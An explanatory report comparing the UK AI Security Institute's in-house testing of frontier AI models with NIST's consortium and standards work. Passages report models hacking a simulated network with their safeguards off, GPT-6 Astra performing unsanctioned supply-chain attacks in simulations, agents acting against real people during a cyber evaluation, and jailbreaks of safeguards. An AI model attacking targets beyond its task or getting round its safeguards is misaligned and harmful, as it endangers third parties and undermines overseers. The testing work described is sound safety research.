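# Testing frontier AI inside government or convening others to do it: the UK AI Security Institute and NIST

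## The two bodies and what counts as independent testing capacity

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the federal government's measurement agency, and most of its AI work has involved bringing companies and experts together to agree on methods. Both governments want to know what the most capable AI systems can do, and how dangerous they are, without relying on the developers' claims. People disagree about which arrangement works better, and about whether the arrangement matters as much as its funding.

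On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports the results of a test that its own staff built and ran. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for measuring how well a model can hack. The staff designed the range in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and did not deliberately plant a way in. They then ran two OpenAI models on it with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Both models broke in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

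On 29 May 2026, NIST announced a new name and a wider brief for a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations. The members currently work in six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to private standards bodies. Another produces templates for documenting datasets and models, and a third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation. The groups produce shared methods. As NIST describes them, none has the job of testing a particular company's new model and announcing the result.

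Those two scenes leave out a small unit within NIST that does test models. This US centre, currently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is separate from the consortium, although the two began together and once had almost the same name. Its staff evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST also lists a joint exercise between the centre and the UK institute, and draft guidance that the centre has released for public comment. The US government therefore has its own testers, so the comparison with the UK is about how much each country's testers can do, and why.

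### Frontier models and ways of testing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The usual source for the definition is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes its wording, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones, plus some narrow systems with similarly harmful abilities. Because the definition depends on today's models, the frontier moves, and a test that separated strong models from weak ones in spring may no longer do so by winter. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the UK institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's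 researchers then built a series of harder simulations, and by December two models had solved the hardest of those.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with something harmful. The Zero Energy range measures capability. Many evaluations are simpler and resemble an exam. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre, is a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the best models got about 67% of the dual-use questions right. The same models often answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, so the results are also evidence about their safeguards.

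Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers improvise rather than putting the same questions to every system, and they continue until they succeed or run out of time. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only show that the attackers were not good enough.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. In a recent case, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 before OpenAI released it to the public. Researchers placed the model in simulated cyber security exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise without being told to. Other language models simulated the entire scenario, so no real computer was at risk, and the filters designed to block such activity were off. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned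 supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Pre-deployment testing is valuable because a developer who learns of a problem before release can still fix it easily. However, the tester depends on the developer for access, since the developer has the only copy of the model at that stage.

### How the bodies came about

Both governments have changed the names of these bodies often enough to cause confusion.

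| Date | UK institute | US centre | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute Consortium (call for members; convened in 2024) |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | |
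| May 2026 | | | NIST AI Consortium |
| Autumn 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | |

The British body started as a taskforce, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute's launch on 2 November 2023 as making the taskforce permanent. Its job from the outset was testing, and UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* described a plan to test new frontier models before release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of the technology.

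That range narrowed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech and made chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime the institute's priorities. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's account seems to fit what the scientists were mostly doing, but not quite the remit announced in 2023, which had included social harms.

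The institute spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up that department, and responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

NIST has long calibrated instruments, sold reference materials that laboratories use to check their measurements, and helped industry write standards. It is not a regulator. It took the same approach to AI, and in January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations.

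President Biden's executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023 gave NIST many tasks, including developing guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute, under NIST, at the British summit on 1 November. The next day, NIST (2023) called for members for a consortium it described as "a core element" of the new institute, and said it would rely heavily on industry and other outside parties to carry out the order. This is why people often treat the consortium and the institute as one thing.

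The testing unit and the consortium have since become more separate. The Commerce Department renamed the unit in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title, while the consortium kept the old name for almost another year. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the unit separately from the AI work of its Information Technology Laboratory, and the unit's tasks included tracking competition between the United States and China.

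The centre's latest change of name has little to do with testing. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so the centre's subject has not changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mix of duties: voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards.

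### Six parts of independent capacity

Neither the UK institute nor the US centre can block a release. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers as one of the defining features of the first AI safety institutes, and according to a document published by a UK Parliament committee, the British one "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, promised in October 2026 to legislate wherever necessary, but that promise does not give the institute a veto in the meantime. If a developer goes ahead despite a worrying result, the testers can tell the developer, ministers and perhaps the public. Their influence depends on knowing something true that the developer has not simply told them.

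Independent evaluation capacity is a public body's ability to choose, run, interpret and report its own tests of frontier models without relying on the developer's word. It has six parts, each of which an outsider can check at least roughly.

1. Skilled staff, meaning people on the public payroll who can build a test and notice when a result looks wrong. Job adverts and headcounts give some idea of this. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put the number of technical experts at the UK institute at over a hundred.
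2. Tests of its own. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means that they do well on those particular questions without being as able as the score suggests. A public body that borrows a well-known test inherits this problem, and one that borrows the developer's test has to trust the developer's idea of what to measure.
3. Computing power. A model may work for hours on a cyber range, and a single run says little, so researchers have to repeat it. The AI Security Institute reports priority access to the UK's public AI computing programme.
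4. Access to models. This comes in degrees: the product that anyone can buy, the same model with its safeguards off, and a model that is not yet on sale. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it without permission. For closed models a tester needs the company's cooperation, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the US centre had made agreements covering pre-deployment testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
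5. Freedom to choose what to test. No government body has this without limit, since ministers set its remit. Kyle (2025) instructed the UK institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and the US centre has instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The relevant freedom is from the companies under test, though a remit that steered testers away from some developers would be a problem too.
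6. Freedom to publish, including results that embarrass a developer or the government itself. The published record shows part of this. It cannot show what the testers held back.

A body can have some of these and lack others. For DualChem, the government picked chemistry as the subject, by Fenkell's account, and the US centre's staff worked alongside Scale's researchers, but Scale built the questions and ran them on roughly 30 models. The centre thus had a real say in what to test but only a share in the testing. NIST's 2023 call for consortium members asked them to bring expertise, models and infrastructure. The consortium may therefore have a great deal of skill, but most of it belongs to organisations other than NIST, and some members could be developers with their own models to defend. The UK institute writes its own tests but has no legal power to make a company hand over an unreleased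 model.

The six parts cannot all be strengthened in the same way. A larger budget can pay for staff, computing time and, over time, good tests, but it does not by itself secure a developer's consent to early access or a minister's willingness to allow an awkward result to be published.

### Three positions

One view is that a government should employ the testers itself, because only people who build and run the tests learn enough to contradict a developer. Another is that it should convene the companies, universities and specialist evaluators who already have the expertise, and turn what they know into methods that everyone can use. A third is that either design would work with proper funding, and that the UK AI Security Institute and NIST differ mostly in how much money they have.

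The people closest to that last view tend to ask for more than money. When the US centre took the name CAISI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and its president, Brad Carson, said that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough "resources and authority". The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. It argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the job, and proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new national laboratory, building on the centre's expertise. Scale depends largely on money, but flexibility depends at least partly on how a government sets up the body and whom it lets the body hire, so the argument about funding is also an argument about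 design.

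## The case for employing the testers: the UK institute's design

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, argued for it in an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said, adding that the job belonged to democratic institutions. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had made the same comparison in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became the institute. He wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests.

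A university or a specialist firm under contract could also be a neutral third party and meet Sunak's objection. The founders needed further reasons to put scientists on the government payroll, and most of them appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which the department thought only governments could bring. Ministers also had to understand the technology better before they could make effective policy on it.

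Jade Leung, who left OpenAI for the institute in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer, also makes a case based on legitimacy. Perrigo's profile of her for Time magazine, *Jade Leung*, quotes her as wanting "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the organisations that develop AI, to make the decisions about it. But the institute does not decide whether a company may release a model, so her argument supports a body with more power than the institute has.

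The national security premise is the strongest reason to employ testers in-house. To judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker, a tester has to know which steps attackers find hard, and governments guard that information closely. The premise about ministers is weaker because it depends on what the testers learn reaching policymakers.

### "Like a startup in the government"

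The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. In 2023 the phrase described some unusual choices, though it sounds like advertising.

Hogarth was a technology investor with no career in the civil service. The UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised it the same agility and delegated authority. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies he would be testing, and he sold his stake after joining. The New York Times reported that Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion.

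When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had recruited people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit safety groups. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth measured the growth in combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from 3 at the start to more than 50 by September and 150 by October. That measure is flattering, since it rises with every hire and falls only when someone leaves. By the plainer measure of headcount, the institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024) and now has more than a hundred technical staff.

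The research leaders came from AI laboratories and universities. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, kept his post at Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The managers came from the centre of government. Ollie Ilott, the first director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office, so he presumably knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall, which the scientists did not. The teams doing the testing can be very small. When The New York Times visited in May 2026, four people were trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax.

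Hogarth also borrowed the software industry's practice of releasing an early version of a product and then improving it. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he listed the institute's "products", including its first published test results and its testing software, and argued that government could keep pace with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate".

Legally, the taskforce was an ordinary part of a government department. The department's top official answered for the taskforce's spending, ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Staff followed the normal rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs they could take after leaving. The taskforce was like a startup only in its leadership, recruitment and political backing.

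That location affects whom the testers work for. A standards body serves the many organisations that will use its methods, and it has to bring them to some agreement. The UK institute's most important reader is a minister. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

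Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Few government laboratories get such a quick response. Leung had a similarly direct route, since she was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

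Testers who cannot block a release need somebody powerful to listen to them, so this access matters a great deal. It makes the institute dependent on the interest of whoever is prime minister, although it has so far survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. The institute has given Parliament less attention. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

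### Public computers and outside grants

Hogarth wanted government researchers to have the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. At first the taskforce worked with the prime minister's data science team to get computing infrastructure. It also helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in the AI Research Resource, which is a national pool of computers for AI researchers.

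The institute now has priority access to that pool and to the government's programme for even larger machines, which it values together at more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole programme, which other researchers also use, rather than equipment belonging to the institute. The computers are useful for fine-tuning, or training a model further for a particular task, and for studying how models work internally. They help less with closed models, which developers usually run on their own machines, because a tester then needs the developer's computers as well as its permission.

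The institute can also award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes some of the early schemes: money for research on risks to society as a whole, a bounty for new evaluations, and a call for collaborators on safeguards and the science of testing. Outside firms had helped from the start. Trail of Bits, a cyber security company, broke a cyber-attack down into separate tasks so its experts could judge how well language models did each one.

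A government that employs testers still has to bring in other people, but somebody on its own staff can tell whether a contractor's test is any good. The staff may be able to manage only so much of this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for instance by turning the institute into a research funder.

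### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute set out its testing procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, after about a year of work. The paper described parts of the procedure as unfinished, and staff may have changed it in the two years since, but the paper is still a good guide to what a government tester does.

The institute's staff look for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government has special expertise and others are not already doing the work. They then trace how the harm could happen. If the worry is that a chatbot could help an inexperienced criminal attack a company's network, the test prompts should read like a beginner's. Staff may take them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. The test should also cover several kinds of hacking, because the institute has found that a model's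 performance can vary greatly between them.

The team also has to choose which models to test, since in 2024 it could not test every new release. It chose them by how widely available they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated using the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide.

To test hacking ability, the institute often uses a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. For chemistry and biology, staff write questions and sometimes run trials in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another uses existing tools such as internet search. Comparing the groups shows how much difference the model makes. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so staff use a safer substitute and have to show that it measures something relevant. They also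 look for ways to give credit for partial success, because a test that every current model fails completely wouldn't show when a model was getting close to passing.

Before receiving the model, the team writes down its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kinds of claim it expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers review these. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a release is near and makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing a result.

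**Obtaining the model.** Companies provide unreleased models voluntarily. The institute asks for both the planned release version and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to switch the safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It also asks the company not to log the tests, because a developer with a record of the questions could prepare its next model for them. The institute gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and only people on a named list can see the sensitive material.

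The institute also asks to talk to the company's engineers and to see the company's own test results to help calibrate the institute's tests. This is sensible, but it brings the developer's view back into a process that is supposed to be independent. The preregistered plan gives some protection because the team has already decided what to measure.

A model may fail a task only because it received a bad prompt. To draw out its full ability, testers try different instructions and settings, fine-tune the model, break its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it use tools and work through a problem in stages. They keep practice tasks separate from those in the final test, because reusing them might exaggerate the model's ability. The institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker might. A high score is therefore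 better evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is harmless.

Giving a model realistic tools is also risky. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and was able to resume most evaluation work by October.

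A capture-the-flag exercise is easy to mark because the model either finds the hidden text or does not. Written answers are harder to mark, so experts draw up a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and staff check its marks against those of human experts. Staff then compare the final scores with those of people or earlier models. The institute planned to use three tiers of testing, so that a cheap test could show where a more expensive one was worthwhile.

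| Tier | When staff use it | What they do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests across many areas | 1–2 weeks, including quality checks and reporting |
| 2 | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in ability | Manual attempts to draw out ability, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| 3 | After a large jump in ability or a worrying tier 2 result | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes trials with people | Several weeks |

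The scheme's obvious weak point, which the institute itself raised, is that a false negative in tier 1 could mean nobody ever runs the tests that would have found the problem.

**Reporting to the developer and to ministers.** The institute aims to give developers its findings before release. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses it finds and then report back. Officials also receive findings that are too sensitive to publish, and the institute works with the security agencies to prepare for the threats it identifies.

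In 2024 the institute said it aimed to publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive information, and that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Sometimes it names the model, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. At other times it combines results to show broad trends, as in the Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on evaluations of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

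### Inspect

The institute's researchers write their tests in Inspect, a software framework they built for their own use and released publicly in spring 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the right answer or a description of a good one. The solver controls how the model attempts each item. It may send the model the question and collect the reply, or it may let the model run commands on a computer over many steps. The scorer marks the result, either by comparing it with the right answer or by asking another model to apply a marking scheme.

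Because the parts are separate, a researcher can change one and leave the rest alone. In the hacking example, the team could test a new model without rewriting the exercise. It could also keep the model and the tasks but provide better tools, to find out how much of an earlier failure was due to the set-up.

Hogarth hoped that open software would help governments, companies and universities to coordinate. Ilott and Leung reported after the first year that other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect. The institute also released dozens of ready-made evaluations for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that by November 2026 the users included several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States. They think Inspect could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it.

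Anyone can inspect the software that runs an evaluation, but the institute keeps its most sensitive test questions private. This secrecy limits overfitting, but it also prevents outsiders from fully checking the institute's results.

### What officials learn from running the tests

Even if a company accurately reports that its new model refuses almost every request for help with hacking, an official reading the report does not know how long the refusals would hold up against someone who kept trying. Davies's team knew this about one recent version of ChatGPT because they had broken through its safeguards in about six hours. They also knew how they had done it, and therefore what sort of attacker could do the same. In 2023 the institute and the company Faculty AI found that basic prompts could break a model's safeguards immediately, and that fairly unskilled people could use more sophisticated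 methods, which took a couple of hours. Ministers can use such details to judge whether to worry about ordinary criminals or only about hostile states.

Government testers can also put the same questions to models from different companies. The institute's researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. A company can test its competitors' models once they are on sale, but it will rarely see them earlier. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, some before release, so it could track progress across the whole frontier.

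A less obvious benefit is that people who build tests learn how tests fail. They have seen a model do badly because of a clumsy prompt and do well because the grading was too lenient, so they know what to ask when a company presents a reassuring number. This seems to me the best part of the argument, but it is also the hardest to prove, because nobody has compared the decisions of officials who run tests with those of officials who only read about them. Most of the testimony comes from people who built the institute or worked there, including Peter Wallich, a former adviser. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he describes how public sector rules get in the way of technical experts, but the article still concludes that governments can assess frontier AI only if they build and keep deep technical skill of their own.

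Testers can know a model first-hand without knowing how the company made it. The institute says its close work with developers gives it privileged access to their development approaches, but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their safety methods but keep the details of training to themselves. Even so, the testers mostly learn how a model behaves and have to infer why.

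### Duplication and speed

AI companies have safety teams with full access to their models, which they don't have to negotiate for. A permanent government team might spend public money repeating those teams' work. The department seems to have expected this complaint in 2023, when it promised that the institute would work with existing organisations to avoid duplication.

Some duplication is intended, though. When a second laboratory repeats a measurement, it either makes the first result more believable or reveals a mistake that someone needs to find. The institute called itself a "secondary check" in 2024 for this reason. The complaint about duplication is stronger when the second test adds nothing, as when both teams run the same public questions in the same way. Government testers justify their cost when they use secret knowledge, compare several companies or attack a model in ways its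 developer did not think of.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. Leung told The New York Times that the speed of the technology, compared with that of the governments that had to respond, kept her up at night. Wallich similarly says that evaluations tend to lag behind the release of new systems, and that some risks appear only once companies and public agencies are using them. He adds that the number of safety staff in public bodies grows more slowly than private research. The institute's most thorough tests take several weeks, and a developer may not delay a release for them.

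A permanent team can do much of the work before a model arrives, including preparing its software, tasks and draft reports. A government that assembled experts for each release would first have to arrange contracts and security checks. The quick publication on Mythos suggests that this preparation saves time. When models beat the existing tests, as they did in 2026, the people who built those tests are still there to make harder ones.

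None of that helps if the danger arises before there is a finished model to test. The AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. It plans to use what it has learned from three years of testing to work out better practices with the developers. The practices could later inform formal technical standards, but the institute does not seek to make the practices compulsory.

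## The case for convening others: NIST's consortium, guidance and partners

NIST worked on standards long before AI, while the UK institute is turning to them after three years of testing. When NIST called for consortium members in November 2023, its senior adviser Jacob Taylor said the agency was responsible for "helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products". He wanted the new US institute to be "highly interactive" and to bring in outsiders because the technology was emerging so quickly, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that government can keep up.

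In 75 days, NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in joining its consortium, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The listed members range from Boeing and Baylor College of Medicine to Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. A medical school knows which wrong answers would hurt a patient, and no government testing team could hire people with such knowledge for every industry that uses AI. This argument for convening others is weaker for the dangers that the UK institute concentrates on. A seed company can't say much about whether a chatbot would help someone make anthrax, and many of the people who could judge that already work for governments.

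NIST also hopes to earn companies' cooperation by being neutral. It can't fine a company or stop it selling a product, so a company risks less by showing NIST a model's failures than by showing them to a regulator. The frontier developers did join NIST's consortium. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, was a founding member, and MeriTalk (2026), a news site covering government technology, names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as members too. But joining is easy for a large company, and it doesn't prove that the company will be candid. Neutrality also doesn't distinguish NIST from the UK institute, which has no regulatory powers either and still receives unreleased models. The case for neutrality is therefore a case for keeping testing separate from regulation, which both countries have done.

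NIST's case is stronger when it talks about methods that other people can repeat. If two laboratories test the same model and get different scores, a buyer cannot tell whether the model behaves inconsistently or the laboratories measured different things. A shared method helps narrow the possible explanations. It is also more widely useful than a single result, because a bank, a hospital and a foreign government can each use it to test the system they have bought.

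Specialist evaluators seem to have wanted NIST to convene others. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, praised NIST in its *AISIC Member Perspectives* for taking the complexities of AI measurement seriously. Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, hoped for "a robust field of AI evaluations". Although both organisations could already run their own tests, neither could get several hundred others to agree on what a good test looks like.

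### Joining, and what members sign

According to ExecutiveGov, another trade news site, an organisation that wants to join the consortium sends NIST a letter of interest with its address, a contact and the roles it could play. The letter should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in it as proprietary. Applications had a deadline in 2023, but under the rules NIST (2026) published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, organisations can apply at any time and the agency will probably review applications twice a year.

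Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. NIST then selects on a first-come, first-served basis from organisations with relevant technical capabilities and complete letters. Membership therefore shows that an organisation is technically capable and was reasonably prompt, not that NIST thought it the best in its field.

A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. NIST expected the first members to offer expertise, models, infrastructure, data and products, as well as space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

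Members' contributions can be modest. Civic Hacker, a small software company, offered staff, software, prototypes and memos. NIST provides a place to share data and findings, and its scientists work alongside the members, but it does not promise to use what a member offers. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) but not money, so members have to cover their own costs.

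According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must name every employee who takes part, even informally, and a new employee can't take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that NIST may also set up separate groups for national security research, with extra security rules, and that NIST alone would decide which members take part.

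The agreement also limits what members may say in public. The 2026 version gives them a short statement about the consortium, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", and forbids them to go beyond it, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. Members must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance. Some of these limits are sensible, since a company could otherwise imply that the government had approved its product. But the consortium began with a promise of "open and transparent" work, and a member who thought the work was going badly would apparently need NIST's permission to write about it.

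### From five work areas to six task groups

During 2024 the members worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. In May 2026 NIST reorganised the work into six task groups.

| Task group | What it is supposed to produce |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Draft standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use |
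| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Tools for assessing risks and impacts in ARIA, a NIST research programme |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | An account of the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, in order of priority |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, bad reasoning and attacks when intelligence analysts use language models |
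| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared findings on how to evaluate AI where it bears on chemical and biological security |

The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST is restarting the chemical and biological group from the earlier consortium. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups. NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, so the work had evidently slowed before then.

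The consortium's job is now to promote the use of American AI as well as to measure AI. Companies and governments abroad may find it harder to accept NIST as a neutral judge of methods while it also promotes one country's products.

Developers submit chatbots to NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which measures how robust they are, both technically and in context. Under the terms in NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, NIST will not use the programme to test systems for oversight, reporting or certification. These terms probably make developers more willing to cooperate, but they also mean that a bad result has no official consequence.

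### A guidance document, from draft to final text

Most of NIST's guidance on AI builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot for its customers. To govern the risk, it would give somebody the authority to withdraw the chatbot. It would map the risk by working out who will use the chatbot and how a wrong answer could harm them. It would then measure how often wrong answers occur, and manage the problem by fixing the chatbot, limiting its use or cancelling the launch. The company decides how much risk to accept, because NIST does not set a pass mark.

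The framework came out just as chatbots were becoming popular, and it contains little that is specific to them. President Biden therefore told NIST, in his executive order, to write a companion document on generative AI. NIST published a draft of this Generative AI Profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June from anyone who wanted to send them, including the companies that would use the document. NIST's staff decided what to change and issued the final text on 26 July. The revision was substantial, reducing the number of suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200.

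The final profile covers twelve risks, including a model's confident false answers, which NIST calls "confabulation", and help with chemical or biological weapons. NIST sorts its suggested actions for companies by risk and by the framework's four functions. The actions include testing a system before deploying it, tracking where content came from and disclosing incidents.

If a company ignores this guidance, NIST does nothing, because both the framework and the profile are voluntary. A customer might enforce the guidance instead, by refusing to buy from the company or by writing the framework into a contract. Consortium members later worked on a template for organisations to report how they were managing the risks in the profile. The template is also voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to fill it in.

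Guidance can still affect how other people design tests. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of powerful models take a "marginal risk" approach, which means asking how much a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. A correct answer about a poison matters less if the attacker could have found it in a library. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends much the same approach for tests of dangerous capabilities and compares it with NIST's. Following this advice takes more work than marking answers right or wrong, because evaluators have to study attackers as well as models.

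With the "zero drafts", NIST wants to get such methods into formal standards. Private organisations write most American technical standards, and their committees can take years. NIST gathers views from interested parties, writes as thorough a draft as it can, and submits it to a standards body, which can then rewrite or drop it. NIST accepts that loss of control because a formal standard can be used more widely than an agency's advice. Buyers put standards into contracts, and foreign regulators may refer to them.

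### DualChem, a test built by a partner

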